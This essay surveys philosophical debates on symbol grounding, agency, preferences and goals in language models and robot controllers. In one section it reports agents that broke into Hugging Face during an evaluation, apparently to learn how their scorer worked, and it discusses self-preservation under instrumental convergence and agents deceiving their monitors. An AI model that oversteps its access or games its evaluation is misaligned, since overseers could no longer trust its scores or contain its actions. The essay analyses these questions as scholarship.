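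Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but has never seen what any program does with an input. Real training text includes some of this information, because programmers often post a program together with its output. Human feedback also gives a model responses to what it says, which the octopus lacked while it was learning to predict B's replies.

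Barandiaran and Almendros doubt thought experiments of this kind for a different reason. They estimate that a person working 40 hours a week, at ten seconds per calculation, would need about 500 million years to do the arithmetic that GPT-3, a model from 2020, uses to summarise a short essay. They suspect that intuitions about the man in Searle's room may not be reliable at that scale. Their estimate is a good reason to distrust a feeling that nothing in the room could possibly understand, but it is not an argument that something does.

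### Connecting vectors to the world

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models can have states that refer to things in the world, even if they have learned only from text. They accept that these models face a version of Harnad's problem. A model's vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols he criticised, since words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "horse" should end up closer to "mule" than to "Tuesday". But this is still a relation between words, and it doesn't connect the word "horse" to actual horses.

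Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people have meant by "grounding". Harnad wanted to connect words to the senses and to movement, but Mollo and Millière think the problem is really one of *referential* grounding, which a state has when it is about something in the world. According to the theories of representation they draw on, this requires the right causal and historical connection between the state and the thing. Dretske's account of the bird and its pellets is a theory of this type.

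Text gives a model an indirect causal connection to the world. People write that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is, and what they write affects the model's vectors. But if most people wrote "Sydney", "Sydney" would be the better prediction. So training on prediction alone seems to make the model's states answerable to what people write rather than to the facts about Australia. Raters who check the facts will mark "Sydney" down even if most people write it. Their feedback can preserve a state partly because it helps the model get facts about Australia right, much as the taste of the pellets preserved the link between the bird's visual state and its pecking.

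On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Images aren't sufficient either, because a model that learns to match captions to pictures is still judged by whether it has matched two pieces of data correctly.

Mollo and Millière's argument explains well how a model without a body could be wrong about the world, and not only about which words come next. But raters can reward only what seems true to them. If they prefer a flattering falsehood, training will preserve whatever states produce it. The raters also set the standard for success, so we can ask what Müller asked about Steels's robots, namely whose success it is. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that language models have states that refer, but weaker reason to think that they have meanings that don't depend on anybody else's purposes.

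Mollo and Millière don't claim that the models understand language or know what their words mean. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. It is useful at least to an agent that needs to act on facts, since a state that isn't about a bear can't be a consideration in favour of running away from it. *Understanding AI* (2024) goes further than Mollo and Millière. It treats grounding as a matter of degree, with functional, social and causal dimensions, and concludes that language models already understand what they write in an elementary sense.

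Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, disagrees. He admits he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do, but says it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, which would connect its words to what they refer to. He attributes some of its success to regularities in language that show up only in huge quantities of text. Much of the paper is a conversation with GPT-4, whose replies describe his view that language models don't truly understand as in line with current thinking. These replies are poor evidence for his view, because GPT-4 was trained to give answers that people like.

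In terms of Harnad's dictionary, a language model has every definition but not the few hundred words a learner must already know. The people who wrote the definitions did know those words, and the way they used "horse" and "stripes" reflects what horses and stripes are like. That would explain how a model can reason well about zebras without having seen one, but it wouldn't enable the model to find a zebra in a field, which Harnad's test requires. Many current models can pick out a zebra in a photograph, and some control robots, so his objection applies most clearly to text-only models.

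### Is ChatGPT an agent?

Even if ChatGPT's word "umbrella" refers to umbrellas, ChatGPT may not want anyone to stay dry. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, a language model is easily an agent. When you read that it will rain, you infer that you should take an umbrella. A model can make the same inference and tell you to take one, though it can't carry one itself. But Barandiaran and Almendros think an action needs a purpose as well as an output. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, whereas being blown against one by the wind is not.

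They apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had earlier proposed with Di Paolo and Rohde, and conclude that ChatGPT fails two and only partly meets the third.

On *individuality*, Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT depends on people to keep it running rather than sustaining itself. They also find it hard to say whether the system would be the text passing through the network, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which persists whether or not it is processing anything. The network's connections don't change after training, whatever it writes, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

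On their account, ChatGPT fails the *normativity* condition because nothing it does puts it at risk and its standards of success come from outside. The training program measures its errors by a standard that the model plays no part in choosing. As evidence, they say that a language model can often find a mistake in its own answer when someone asks it to look, but doesn't find it otherwise.

*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the source of what it does. ChatGPT responds only when prompted, and its response is determined by the prompt and some randomness. But each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it partly creates what it responds to. Engineers can extend this by giving the model a memory, making it write and criticise plans, connecting it to tools such as a web browser, or having several models check one another. Barandiaran and Almendros think these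 additions bring the model closer to meeting the condition.

Barandiaran and Almendros say much the same of reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one training method, people label thousands of steps as correct or incorrect, a second model learns from these labels to score steps, and its scores then serve as rewards for the first. They compare this to teaching a machine to recognise good steps in recipes and then letting it train a cook. They call the resulting behaviour *purpose-structured*, because the model learned from text written by people with purposes, and *purpose-bounded*, because further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. But they deny that the model has any concern for reaching the goal.

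Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence about mistakes is weak for reasoning models, which often go back and correct a step before anyone has seen the answer. They note that developers now build in this kind of self-evaluation. They can answer that developers also chose what counts as a mistake, but people learned this from their teachers when they learned long division. The stronger part of their case is that the model loses nothing if it gets the answer wrong.

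Barandiaran and Almendros also allow that a web of habits can sustain itself and provide a standard of success, as Barandiaran and Rama proposed. Suppose that a model works in the same office for three years and keeps notes, which affect how it works and so what it writes in later notes. If someone erased half of them, much of what it did might stop making sense. This model would be a better candidate for individuality than ChatGPT answering a single question, although both would use the same network. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that no living body supports these habits, but then their argument would depend mainly on the missing body.

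In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) try to define agency without requiring life or consciousness. They require an agent's actions to depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, as well as on its abilities and surroundings. A cat that has come to like pushing glasses off tables meets this requirement. They conclude that language models aren't agents yet, but that a combination of existing designs might produce one. They also hold that a single-celled organism's responses depend on what kind of organism it is, not on its individual experience. Their definition would therefore exclude the bacterium, which Barandiaran and Almendros treat as a model case of agency. Both pairs of authors think ChatGPT isn't an agent, but they would disagree about what engineers need to add to make it one.

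Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, are much more generous. They describe agency as a combination of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and its possible actions
2. having or acquiring goals
3. estimating how well each action would serve them
4. choosing an action
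5. planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
6. learning when the results differ from what it expected
7. doing all this without outside control.

They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner which learns a map of the room is a limited kind of agent. An agent based on a language model can do much more. If someone asks it for a cinema ticket, it may look up the times, read reviews, consider which films she has liked and buy the ticket without further instructions.

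Yet Chai and Railton say that, for now, people mostly set the end goals of such agents, and the agents form only the smaller goals along the way. They don't think this is essential to agency, since people and animals revise their end goals too. So they disagree with Barandiaran and Almendros mainly about what to call an "agent", and less about where today's goals come from. In *Grounding Intelligence*, Abbate and Gaudenzi describe such systems as having "ungrounded intelligence", which can solve problems but has no motives of its own. They propose a *value* grounding problem to go with Harnad's symbol grounding problem, as a test of whether an artificial system's abilities are grounded.

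### Do language models have preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues presented evidence that language models have more consistent preferences than this suggests. They repeatedly had models choose between two outcomes and checked whether a single ranking could account for the choices. No ranking fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent.

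The rankings also implied values that developers presumably hadn't intended. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, answered as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones.

These results depend on how stable the answers are. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that what models appear to value can change with the format of the question. A forced choice also gives an indifferent model no way to show its indifference. If the model tends slightly towards one nationality whenever it has to choose, the method may make that tendency look like a strong preference. The low rate of cycles is harder to dismiss, since meaningless answers would not usually fit a ranking so well.

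But consistent answers about preferences aren't enough to show that a model wants anything. A novelist could answer hundreds of questions as her miserly hero would, without ever stating circular preferences, and still tip generously. On the theory that a desire is a disposition to act, we would need to know whether a model's answers predict what it does when it has tools and a task. If they did, the preferences could still be the model's own despite coming from human writing and human ratings, just as a person's preferences can be her own despite coming from her upbringing.

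### Final and instrumental goals

A person can have a goal without caring about it for its own sake. Most people don't want to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they do want. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else.

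Nick Bostrom defends two claims about the goals of intelligent agents. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. Staying in existence is one of these, because an agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists. The sand counter would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it did not value survival for its own sake.

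Enactivists think a bacterium has goals because it has to keep itself going. Bostrom's argument reverses that order, since his machine tries to keep itself going because it already has a goal. If he is right, self-protective behaviour is no evidence that a machine has a stake in surviving. The machine might resist being switched off while it was still counting grains, then stop resisting once it had counted the last one.

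Bostrom adds that a program may not need to preserve itself as a particular object, because it can copy itself or move to another computer. He suggests that in a population of such programs, it might make more sense to count agents by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. A thousand copies of a model working towards one goal could then count as a single agent. This offers one answer to Barandiaran and Almendros's difficulty in saying what the system is, but only if the model has a final goal.

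### Drexler's argument from selection

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, points out that Bostrom's argument applies only to systems that act on final goals, and denies that intelligent systems must do so. He thinks we expect them to because every intelligence we knew until recently had evolved. Animals that didn't keep themselves alive left no descendants, so evolution tied all their abilities to survival and reproduction. AI training, by contrast, keeps the connections that reduce errors on a task, and companies keep the models that people find useful. Neither process directly rewards a system for continuing to exist.

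Drexler concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence to a task when someone gives them one. They can represent and pursue goals without having goals that organise everything they do. He notes that a system trained to win a game hasn't been trained to want to play it. Many AI products also consist of several models that run briefly and then stop, so there may be no lasting individual that could have a drive to survive.

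Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to live and gain power, and a model can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts them. Reinforcement learning and some designs can also produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation. Drexler thinks these tendencies depend on particular choices in training and design, and are therefore easier to correct than a drive that shaped the whole system.

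The argument is a good reason not to assume that a language model wants to survive, but it is less convincing as an argument that AI systems want nothing at all, because survival isn't the only thing one can want. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but many sheepdogs are so keen to herd that they also try to herd ducks and children. Drexler could reply that breeders only redirected wants that dogs had inherited from wolves, whereas a language model starts without any. That difference is real, but it leaves open whether rewarding a system in training for persisting with long tasks could create wants.

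He proposes keeping people in charge by dividing the work. Some models would draw up plans, others would help people choose between them, others would carry out limited tasks, and further systems would check the results. None of them would need a large goal of its own. This could work even if he is wrong about wants, as long as the models stay within their tasks.

### Goals that nobody assigned

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR thought the agents did this mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, a subgoal that nobody had assigned them.

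That doesn't settle whether any of the goals were the agents' own. Agents trying to do well in an evaluation have an instrumental reason to learn how the scoring works, so the break-in may have served a goal that people gave them. Or they may have been following a pattern from the many stories about hackers in their training text. A third possibility is that training left them with a lasting tendency to seek out whatever determines their scores. That tendency would be the best candidate for a goal of their own because, like the game-playing system's goal of reaching the right-hand wall, it would have come from their history without anyone wanting it.

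To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to create a situation where knowing about the scorer no longer helped with the task. An agent with a merely instrumental goal should then lose interest in the scorer, while an agent with a lasting tendency might go on looking, even if it did worse on the task as a result. Neither result would show that the agent had a stake, since a low score might leave it no worse off.

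Whichever of these explanations is right, Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in. Chai and Railton warn of agents that protect themselves against interruption, deceive the people monitoring them or secretly divert resources, and an agent could do any of these in pursuit of a goal that a user typed in. Hibbard similarly argued against Searle that a machine's danger lies in what it does. Drexler thinks harm could come even from systems that do exactly what people selected them for, as when social media algorithms keep users engaged by making them angrier.

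The explanation affects what engineers should do next. If the agents broke in only because it helped with their task, a different task or a scorer they can't reach may be enough to stop them. If training has given them a lasting interest in scorers, that interest will carry over to the next task.

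## Robots controlled by language and vision models

If you tell a language model that you have spilled your drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help a kitchen robot that has no vacuum cleaner and couldn't use one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with SayCan, a system in which a language model chooses only among things the robot can do.

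### What engineers mean by grounding

The SayCan robot had wheels, an arm and a set of short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up an apple, each described in English. SayCan gives every skill two scores. A language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step in carrying out the instruction, which Ahn and colleagues call task-grounding. A second network uses the camera image to estimate how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation, which they call world-grounding. SayCan runs the skill with the highest product of the two scores, adds it to the plan and repeats the process until the best next step is "done".

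Suppose the robot is at a counter with an apple in front of it and a sponge out of sight. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Skill | Chance of success here | Usefulness for "I spilled my drink, can you help?" | Product | Usefulness for "Bring me a fruit" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
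| Pick up the apple | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

If the robot relied only on the language model's usefulness scores, it would try to pick up a sponge it can't see. SayCan multiplies each score by the skill's estimated chance of success, so the robot looks for the sponge first. If the person asks for fruit instead, the robot picks up the apple, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. Without an instruction, there would be no usefulness scores, and SayCan would have no basis for choosing one skill over another.

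Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen it chose a correct plan 84 percent of the time and completed the task 74 percent of the time. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81 and 60 percent. When they removed the estimates of success, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67 percent. The drop was much larger, from 64 to 18 percent, on the 11 instructions that tested whether the plan suited the current state of the robot and the kitchen.

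World-grounding predicts whether an act will work, whereas Harnad wanted to know what makes the word "apple" mean apples. The two are related because the score for "pick up the apple" rises when an apple is in view, which connects the phrase to apples and not only to other phrases. But people supplied that connection, since engineers wrote the descriptions and three raters judged the robot's attempts from videos. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if at least two raters thought it had succeeded, and 0 otherwise.

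### From camera images to movements

SayCan's language model never saw the kitchen, and separate programs moved the arm. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, trained a single model to do the whole job, and called this type of system a vision-language-action model. It works in three steps:

1. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the bag about to fall off the table".
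2. It produces eight numbers. One indicates whether the task is finished, six specify how to move and turn the gripper, and the last specifies how far to open it.
3. The robot makes this small movement, the camera takes another image, and the model runs again. The largest version did this one to three times a second.

Brohan and colleagues took models already trained on images and text from the web and trained them further on a mixture of that material and demonstrations recorded on 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. For each moment of a demonstration, this training made the model more likely to produce the recorded movement.

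In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did roughly twice as well as the next best systems with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. It could move an apple to the number 3, and a version that wrote a short plan before moving chose a rock as an improvised hammer. Neither task was in the robot demonstrations used to train it. But Brohan and colleagues found that training on web material taught the robot new uses for the movements in those demonstrations without teaching it any new movements.

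Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) divides control of a robot between two models. If you ask the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the first model looks up your itinerary and the weather forecast and determines that you need a rain jacket. The second turns "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" into movements, and can write out short thoughts before the robot moves. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, the model's next thought was to pick it up with the left hand.

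The developers tested the pair on eight long tasks, including sorting rubbish and packing a suitcase. The pair often scored near 80 percent on a scale that gives credit for partial progress. The developers reported a total failure rate of 22 percent, with 9 points from bad plans, 9 from failed movements and 4 from misjudging when a step was finished. With a general-purpose model as the planner, the rate was 44.5 percent.

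*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that learns from bad attempts as well as good ones. The company trained it on demonstrations, videos of people, material from the web and recordings of earlier robots, including their failures. People scored the attempts from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes. The labels were included in the model's prompts during training so it could learn how good attempts differ from bad ones. When the robot is in use, engineers always prompt it for quality 5 and no mistakes.

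The model receives up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction. It plans 50 small movements at a time, but the robot makes only 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer plan. Ai and colleagues report that it made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes about as well as the company's earlier models, which had been specialised for each task by reinforcement learning. It folded more loads of laundry and built more boxes per hour than they did. It also folded a T-shirt using a type of robot it had not been trained to fold laundry with, and matched expert operators who were controlling that robot by hand for the first time.

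### A robot clearing a table

Suppose someone asks a robot running π0.7 to pick up an object they would use to eat soup. The robot has to find the spoon by sight and grip it, which a text-only model can't do. The case for its having states that are about spoons is therefore much stronger than it is for a text-only model. Searle would say that a man inside the robot could work the arm without knowing what a spoon is, but the man's ignorance wouldn't determine what the robot's states are about.

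The robot only partly passes the test of having meaning of its own. Its internal states are connected to spoons without anyone interpreting them, but people decided what counts as getting "spoon" right. If the robot picks up a fork when asked for a spoon, a person has to mark the mistake later from a recording, because handling the fork does not correct the model.

π0.7 does worse on having goals of its own. Ai and colleagues asked it to put the rubbish in the tub for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what every robot had done in the training data. It managed this much better than the company's earlier models. A model trained on robots that always do the same thing in a given scene will often do that thing regardless of the instruction. One could see this tendency as the beginning of a goal of its own, since it comes from the model's history and goes against the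 user's wishes. But the engineers regard it as a defect, and as they remove it, the robot's behaviour depends more on what people ask for.

An obedient agent can still have goals of its own. A waiter may throw away good plates because his manager insists, but he obeys to keep his job. π0.7 seems to have no such further aim. The engineers even specify how well it should do the job. If they asked for quality 1 instead of quality 5, a model that had learned what the labels meant should clear the table badly, and nothing in its training would make it prefer to do better.

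The robot also has no apparent stake in the plates. If it drops one, its cameras may register the fall and it may change its next movement, but the owner loses the plate. Sensorimotor contact lets the robot detect and affect what happens to things, but doesn't make what happens to them good or bad for the robot.

People who argue for giving AI a body often say that contact with the world helps learning. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, cite a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein with pairs of kittens on a carousel. In each pair, one kitten controlled the movement while the other rode, and both had the same visual input. Only the kitten in control developed normal vision. This is good evidence that acting helps an animal learn to see. But both kittens could go hungry or get hurt, so the experiment doesn't explain how a machine could come to have anything to lose.

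The robot again has part of what responsiveness to reasons requires. It adjusts its movements to what it sees, and it can work towards a picture, generated by a separate network, of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues call this network a world model, but it pictures the result the instruction calls for. Unlike AlphaZero's search, it doesn't compare the results of different acts. A picture of the glasses safely in the tub won't show that moving them in a certain way would break them.

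Gemini Robotics 1.5 comes closer, because its planner can take the forecast as a reason to pack a rain jacket. Its action model also made more progress on tasks with several steps when it wrote out its thoughts before moving. That suggests the thoughts help govern what the robot does, as Hooker and Kim require, rather than being made up afterwards. But the rain is a reason to pack the jacket because the traveller would get wet in London, so the reason is the traveller's rather than the robot's.

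### Batteries, self-preservation and reward

Engineers could make the table-clearing robot return to a charger when its battery was low, as the vacuum cleaner does. Both machines would have this rule because their owners want them ready for work. Whether the robot also had a stake in recharging would depend on what it would lose if the battery ran flat.

It is often unclear what would be lost if one of these robots had its whole body destroyed. RT-2 was too large for the computers that robots usually carry, so Brohan and colleagues ran it on remote machines that could serve several robots at once. If one robot had been destroyed, the same model would have gone on controlling the others. The imaginary vacuum cleaner had more to lose, because its memory would have been erased if its power had failed.

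Paolo and colleagues think embodied agents should "prioritize their continued existence" and their ties to people. They argue that language models make things up because they can't properly care about the truth, and that an agent with these priorities would learn the value of truth. An agent that had to find its own charger would be better off with a true belief about where the charger was.

An agent can give priority to something without having a stake in it. A bodyguard puts a client's survival first, but the client is the one who dies if the bodyguard fails. If engineers tell a robot to put its own survival first, they have given it another goal. The robot could then protect itself without having a stake in surviving, like Bostrom's sand-counting machine.

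Paolo and colleagues also ask why an intelligent agent would do anything in the first place. An agent's purpose is clear in chess but not in an open world. They favour a theory on which agents act to reduce surprise and uncertainty, though they say that what drives an agent beyond survival is still debated. A robot in a dark cupboard would meet very few surprises, so the theory has to explain why it would come out. One answer could be that the robot expects to be somewhere else, but then we would need to know where that expectation came from.

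Learning from reward is more likely to change the conclusion about whether these robots have goals. On Butlin's account, a robot could acquire a goal if it learned to fold shirts by reinforcement learning that took account of the later effects of its movements. Physical Intelligence's specialised models may meet that condition. π0.7 is harder to judge because it learned partly from recordings of those models at work, a process Ai and colleagues compare to distillation. In this respect, π0.7 resembles Butlin's imaginary network that learned to play Atari games by copying DQN.

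Butlin therefore seems committed to saying that a specialised model might have the goal of folding shirts while π0.7, which folds more of them per hour, does not. Someone who thinks a robot's history doesn't matter can say that both models have the goal or that neither does. In any case, the reward doesn't give either model a stake in the result, since a well-folded shirt leaves the robot no better off than a crumpled one.

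### Does intelligence need a body?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much a body matters. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (January 2026), Ma and Narayanan count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what will happen, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. They argue that a program without a body could meet all four conditions.

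They think prediction doesn't require grounding, since language models predict text well from statistical patterns. The other abilities require it. To have motivation, a program must rank some states of its environment above others, and to understand causes, it must be able to act and observe the results. But the environment can be digital. For example, a program can learn about causes by changing a line of code and finding that the website no longer loads.

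Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that works on the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It fixes other people's code for pay, writes small programs, and does more of whatever pays best. A person sets the agent's goal, transfers the money, and gets the agent past websites that block bots, but the agent has to come up with all the ideas.

The paper argues persuasively that an agent could be very competent without a body. It concedes that AI will probably become intelligent *first* through embodiment, because a rich enough digital world would be hard to build. But it doesn't try to show that the agent would have its own reasons to act. The agent it describes has a reason to sell code repairs because somebody asked it for money. The paper treats the ability to create new goals as a specifically human feature of intelligence, and allows that an "uncaring computer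 algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent.

Ma and Narayanan also reply to the view that intelligence is rooted in the need to survive. They say survival is only a difficult, long-lasting goal, and that an equally difficult goal in a digital world would require just as much intelligence. This may be right about intelligence, but it doesn't address why enactivists care about survival. Enactivists think a bacterium's need to keep itself going explains how anything can be a goal *for the bacterium*. Giving the internet agent a harder goal would require more skill, but it wouldn't make the goal any more the agent's own.

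They add in a footnote that computing and energy cost the agent practically nothing. Suppose it had to pay for its server out of its earnings, and the hosting company would erase its program and all its notes if it fell behind. This agent would have a better claim to a stake than a robot whose model is safely stored elsewhere, even though it has no arms. A backup copy would weaken the claim, and Ma and Narayanan stress that a computation doesn't depend on any particular machine. So their argument gives some support to the idea that a stake doesn't require a body either, but only for an agent that can't move to another computer.

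Wallis, in *LLMs and the ZPD* (May 2026), defends embodiment but thinks that having a body isn't the main point. He prefers the term *situated action* and says that meaning is grounded in the relationship between an agent and its environment. His example is a simulated Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, that finds its way through a maze. It can do things like go west, go east, eat or sleep, and it remembers which behaviours were available at each point and which one it chose. To decide what to do next, it finds a memory of a similar sequence that led to eating and does what it did then.

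Wallis says the Roomba has no goals because it contains no picture of a future state to reach. Its records don't refer to things in the maze and can't be true or false. He compares this to telling a teenager to get to a supermarket by going to where they had their phone repaired and following the road until they see the sign. The teenager can get there without a map in their head. He thinks animals and infants choose their actions this way, and that people have to learn from others how to reason with symbols that stand for things.

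The Roomba shows that a system can find food without representing food as its goal. It could still have a goal, since a bean shoot grows towards the light without picturing it. The better reason to deny that the Roomba has a goal of its own is that Wallis programmed it to prioritise eating. His theory explains how an agent can act sensibly in its surroundings, but not where its priorities come from. His example doesn't require a physical body, because the maze is simulated, and neither does Ma and Narayanan's. Wallis and Ma and Narayanan disagree mainly about whether an agent's symbols have to refer to things, and much less about whether it needs a body.

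Wallis's account of how children learn language has more to do with reasons to act. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development", the ZPD of the title, for situations in which a child learns to think with an adult's help. In Wallis's example, a toddler, Amara, wakes up and says "duck". She may not be referring to anything, but her grandfather assumes she wants to see the ducks and takes her to the pond. After enough mornings like this, she learns that saying "duck" can get her a trip to the pond.

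One could try to raise a robot the same way, by treating its noises as requests until it learned to make them. But Amara enjoyed the ducks before she could ask for them, and if her grandfather misunderstands her, she can protest until he gets it right. By contrast, if Wallis changed the Roomba's priority from eating to sleeping, it would look for a memory that ended in sleep.
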